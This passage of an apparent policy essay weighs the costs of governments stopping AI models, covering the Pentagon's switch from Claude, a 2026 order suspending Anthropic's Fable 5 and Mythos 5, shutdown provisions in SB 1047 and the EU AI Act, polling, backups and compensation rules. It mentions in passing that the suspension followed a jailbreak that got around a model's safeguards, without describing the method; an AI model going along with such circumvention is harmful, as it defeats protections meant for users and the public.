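The Pentagon only had to change AI suppliers and never had to work without AI. It could take six months to stop using Claude because the dispute was about contract terms. That would have been far too long if officials had believed Claude was about to cause a disaster.

Courts then disagreed about the wider blacklisting of Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company by telling other agencies and contractors to cut ties (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In a separate case the following month, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin limited the order's reach because it punished a company for its position, not because of its cost to users.

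The government may also have exempted itself for a time. *Pentagon Moves to Replace Anthropic's Claude Amid Rising Tensions*, an article on the investment website Value the Markets, reports that the National Security Agency was still testing a preview of Claude Mythos on classified networks in April. The report needs confirmation. If it is true, one part of the military was testing Anthropic's newest technology while contractors were giving up the older models.

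### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The public got no transition period when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and obeyed it the same day, although it publicly disagreed. Telecom operators also usually obey when a government orders them to cut the internet.

The contrast with the Pentagon's six months fits the idea that officials are more careful about costs they bear themselves, but there are other explanations. Fable was three days old, so few businesses could have depended on it, and officials believed it posed a security risk that would have continued through a long notice period. A better test would be an urgent order against a model that businesses had used for a year.

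The government restored access in stages. Fortune reported that two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable stayed off. This was a kind of selective access, although these users protect other people's systems as well as their own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened US allies' cyber capabilities. An American official deciding whether to shut down a model has little reason to count those losses, because the people affected don't vote or pay tax in the United States.

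### What laws and proposals provide

The main legal powers to stop an AI model contain few rules about cost. The June order relied on export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans. They would also make a similar order easier to issue next time, since fewer American customers would complain.

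To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to DW. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. None of the reported terms gave customers advance notice or compensation.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not exempt essential services from a shutdown or offer users compensation.

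Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary and appropriate. The Commission could consider users' losses when deciding what is appropriate, but the article sets no method for estimating them. It also includes no exemption for hospitals or other essential services and no compensation for users.

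Amodei's proposed legislation would put most of the burden on developers. It covers risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working within AI companies, limits on the pace of development, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Customers could presumably use the new model during the wait, so the developer would lose research time but few sales.

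*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Such liability could compensate the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack, but it would not obviously help a business that lost its AI tools because of a government order.

If developers had to compensate such a business when their own carelessness led to a recall, they would have more reason to test models before release. If the treasury had to pay, officials would have more reason to check the evidence before ordering a recall. A rule based on fault could encourage both precautions, though a court might take years to decide who was at fault.

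### Industry's arguments and the replies

Anthropic objected to the June order mainly because of the precedent it set. The government had acted on a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic argued that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak. It wrote that recalling every model with a similar weakness would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

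The loss from one recall is not enough to judge that argument, because customers coped with the suspension of Fable largely by using other models, and a standard that every model fails would leave them without that option. But the government did not apply the standard to the whole industry, and it lifted the restrictions on Fable within three weeks. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

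Anthropic also argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that had worried officials. If so, attackers could switch models as easily as customers could, and the order made nobody much safer. In general, the similar models that keep down the cost of stopping one model can also remove the benefit of stopping it.

Amodei opposes broader stops, arguing that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks the technology can be safe and expects it to bring great benefits. But he does want development to slow down. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. Lifland expects that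 making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Their disagreement with Lifland is therefore mostly about how much time safety requires. A better estimate of lost GDP would not settle it, because even a large loss could be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, and any loss would be wasted if the pause achieved nothing.

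### Polls about pace and price

In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a US public-opinion research centre, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast. This suggests that many voters would accept a delay before release, when the developer bears most of the cost. The poll is much weaker evidence of support for switching off tools that people already use, because someone can want slower development and still be angry when the chatbot they use at work disappears.

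No widely cited poll seems to ask Americans what they would pay to stop AI. A 30-day stop of all advanced models would cost about $360 per US household under the middle estimate of $48 billion, and about $1,300 under the high estimate of $176 billion. A pollster could give each of three randomly chosen groups a different household cost, $50, $360 or $1,300, and see how far support falls as the cost rises. The question should also describe the danger, since people might pay $360 to prevent an imminent attack on the power grid but not to allow more time for routine tests.

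Poll answers about shutting down AI may not predict what people do when they lose access. In an experiment in India by Garimella and colleagues, two days offline did not reduce support for internet shutdowns, but the participants were people who could manage without a connection. A poll on AI should report separate results for people whose work depends on it, who may be a minority of voters but would notice a shutdown within hours.

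### Lowering the cost of a justified stop

The most direct way to make shutting down an AI system less disruptive is to keep alternatives ready. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, and that it now wanted several. Having several models protects users if one supplier stops, but if a danger affects every advanced model, users need older software or staff who still know how to do the work.

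Preparation could greatly reduce the cost of a short stop. In the one-day American example, it might raise the share of work made up from 50 to 75 percent and remove the restart delay, which would cut the middle estimate from $1.5 billion to about $0.5 billion. Because backups cost money to maintain every year, they are most worthwhile for services where a short interruption could kill people.

Rehearsing an AI shutdown would show which backups work. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for an afternoon, with doctors ready to turn them back on, and record which tasks stopped and how long staff took to do them by hand. The results would also improve cost estimates, since surveys of how much firms use AI provide little information about what happens when they lose it. A short rehearsal would miss problems that build up over weeks, such as staff exhaustion and growing backlogs.

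Officials can also order a shutdown in stages. They might first stop new customers from signing up, then stop AI agents that act without supervision, and leave supervised use in essential services until last. This would give most users time to switch to an alternative. But it would work poorly against a fast-moving danger, and an attacker might look for access through one of the exempt services. In that case officials would have to stop everything at once and restore essential users first, as they did with Mythos 5.

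The main objection to all of these measures is that they also lower the economic cost of abusive shutdowns. Iran's domestic network reduced the cost of cutting off foreign websites, and a restriction that costs less may last longer. If companies can run for a month without a particular AI model, a government that dislikes the model's answers risks less economic damage by banning it.

Cost has provided little protection against abusive internet shutdowns. Reducing the cost of an AI shutdown may therefore be worthwhile if it makes an emergency stop possible, even if it gives up some of that protection. It also matters whose costs a measure reduces. Backup systems for hospitals help patients no matter who orders the shutdown, while a permanent exemption for ministries mainly makes the shutdown easier to order. Officials would have a reason to keep the shutdown short if they lost their own non-essential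 AI tools at the same time as everyone else.

Compensation could discourage abuse too, but it might make an honest government hesitate during an emergency. As a compromise, the law could require no compensation for the first three days, then make the government cover businesses' proven losses until it restores access or a court finds the developer at fault. A government could then act quickly on incomplete evidence, but a longer shutdown would cost it more. A leader who wanted to silence a chatbot before an election could still do so for the final three days of the campaign, so the law would also need to let a judge review the order within hours.
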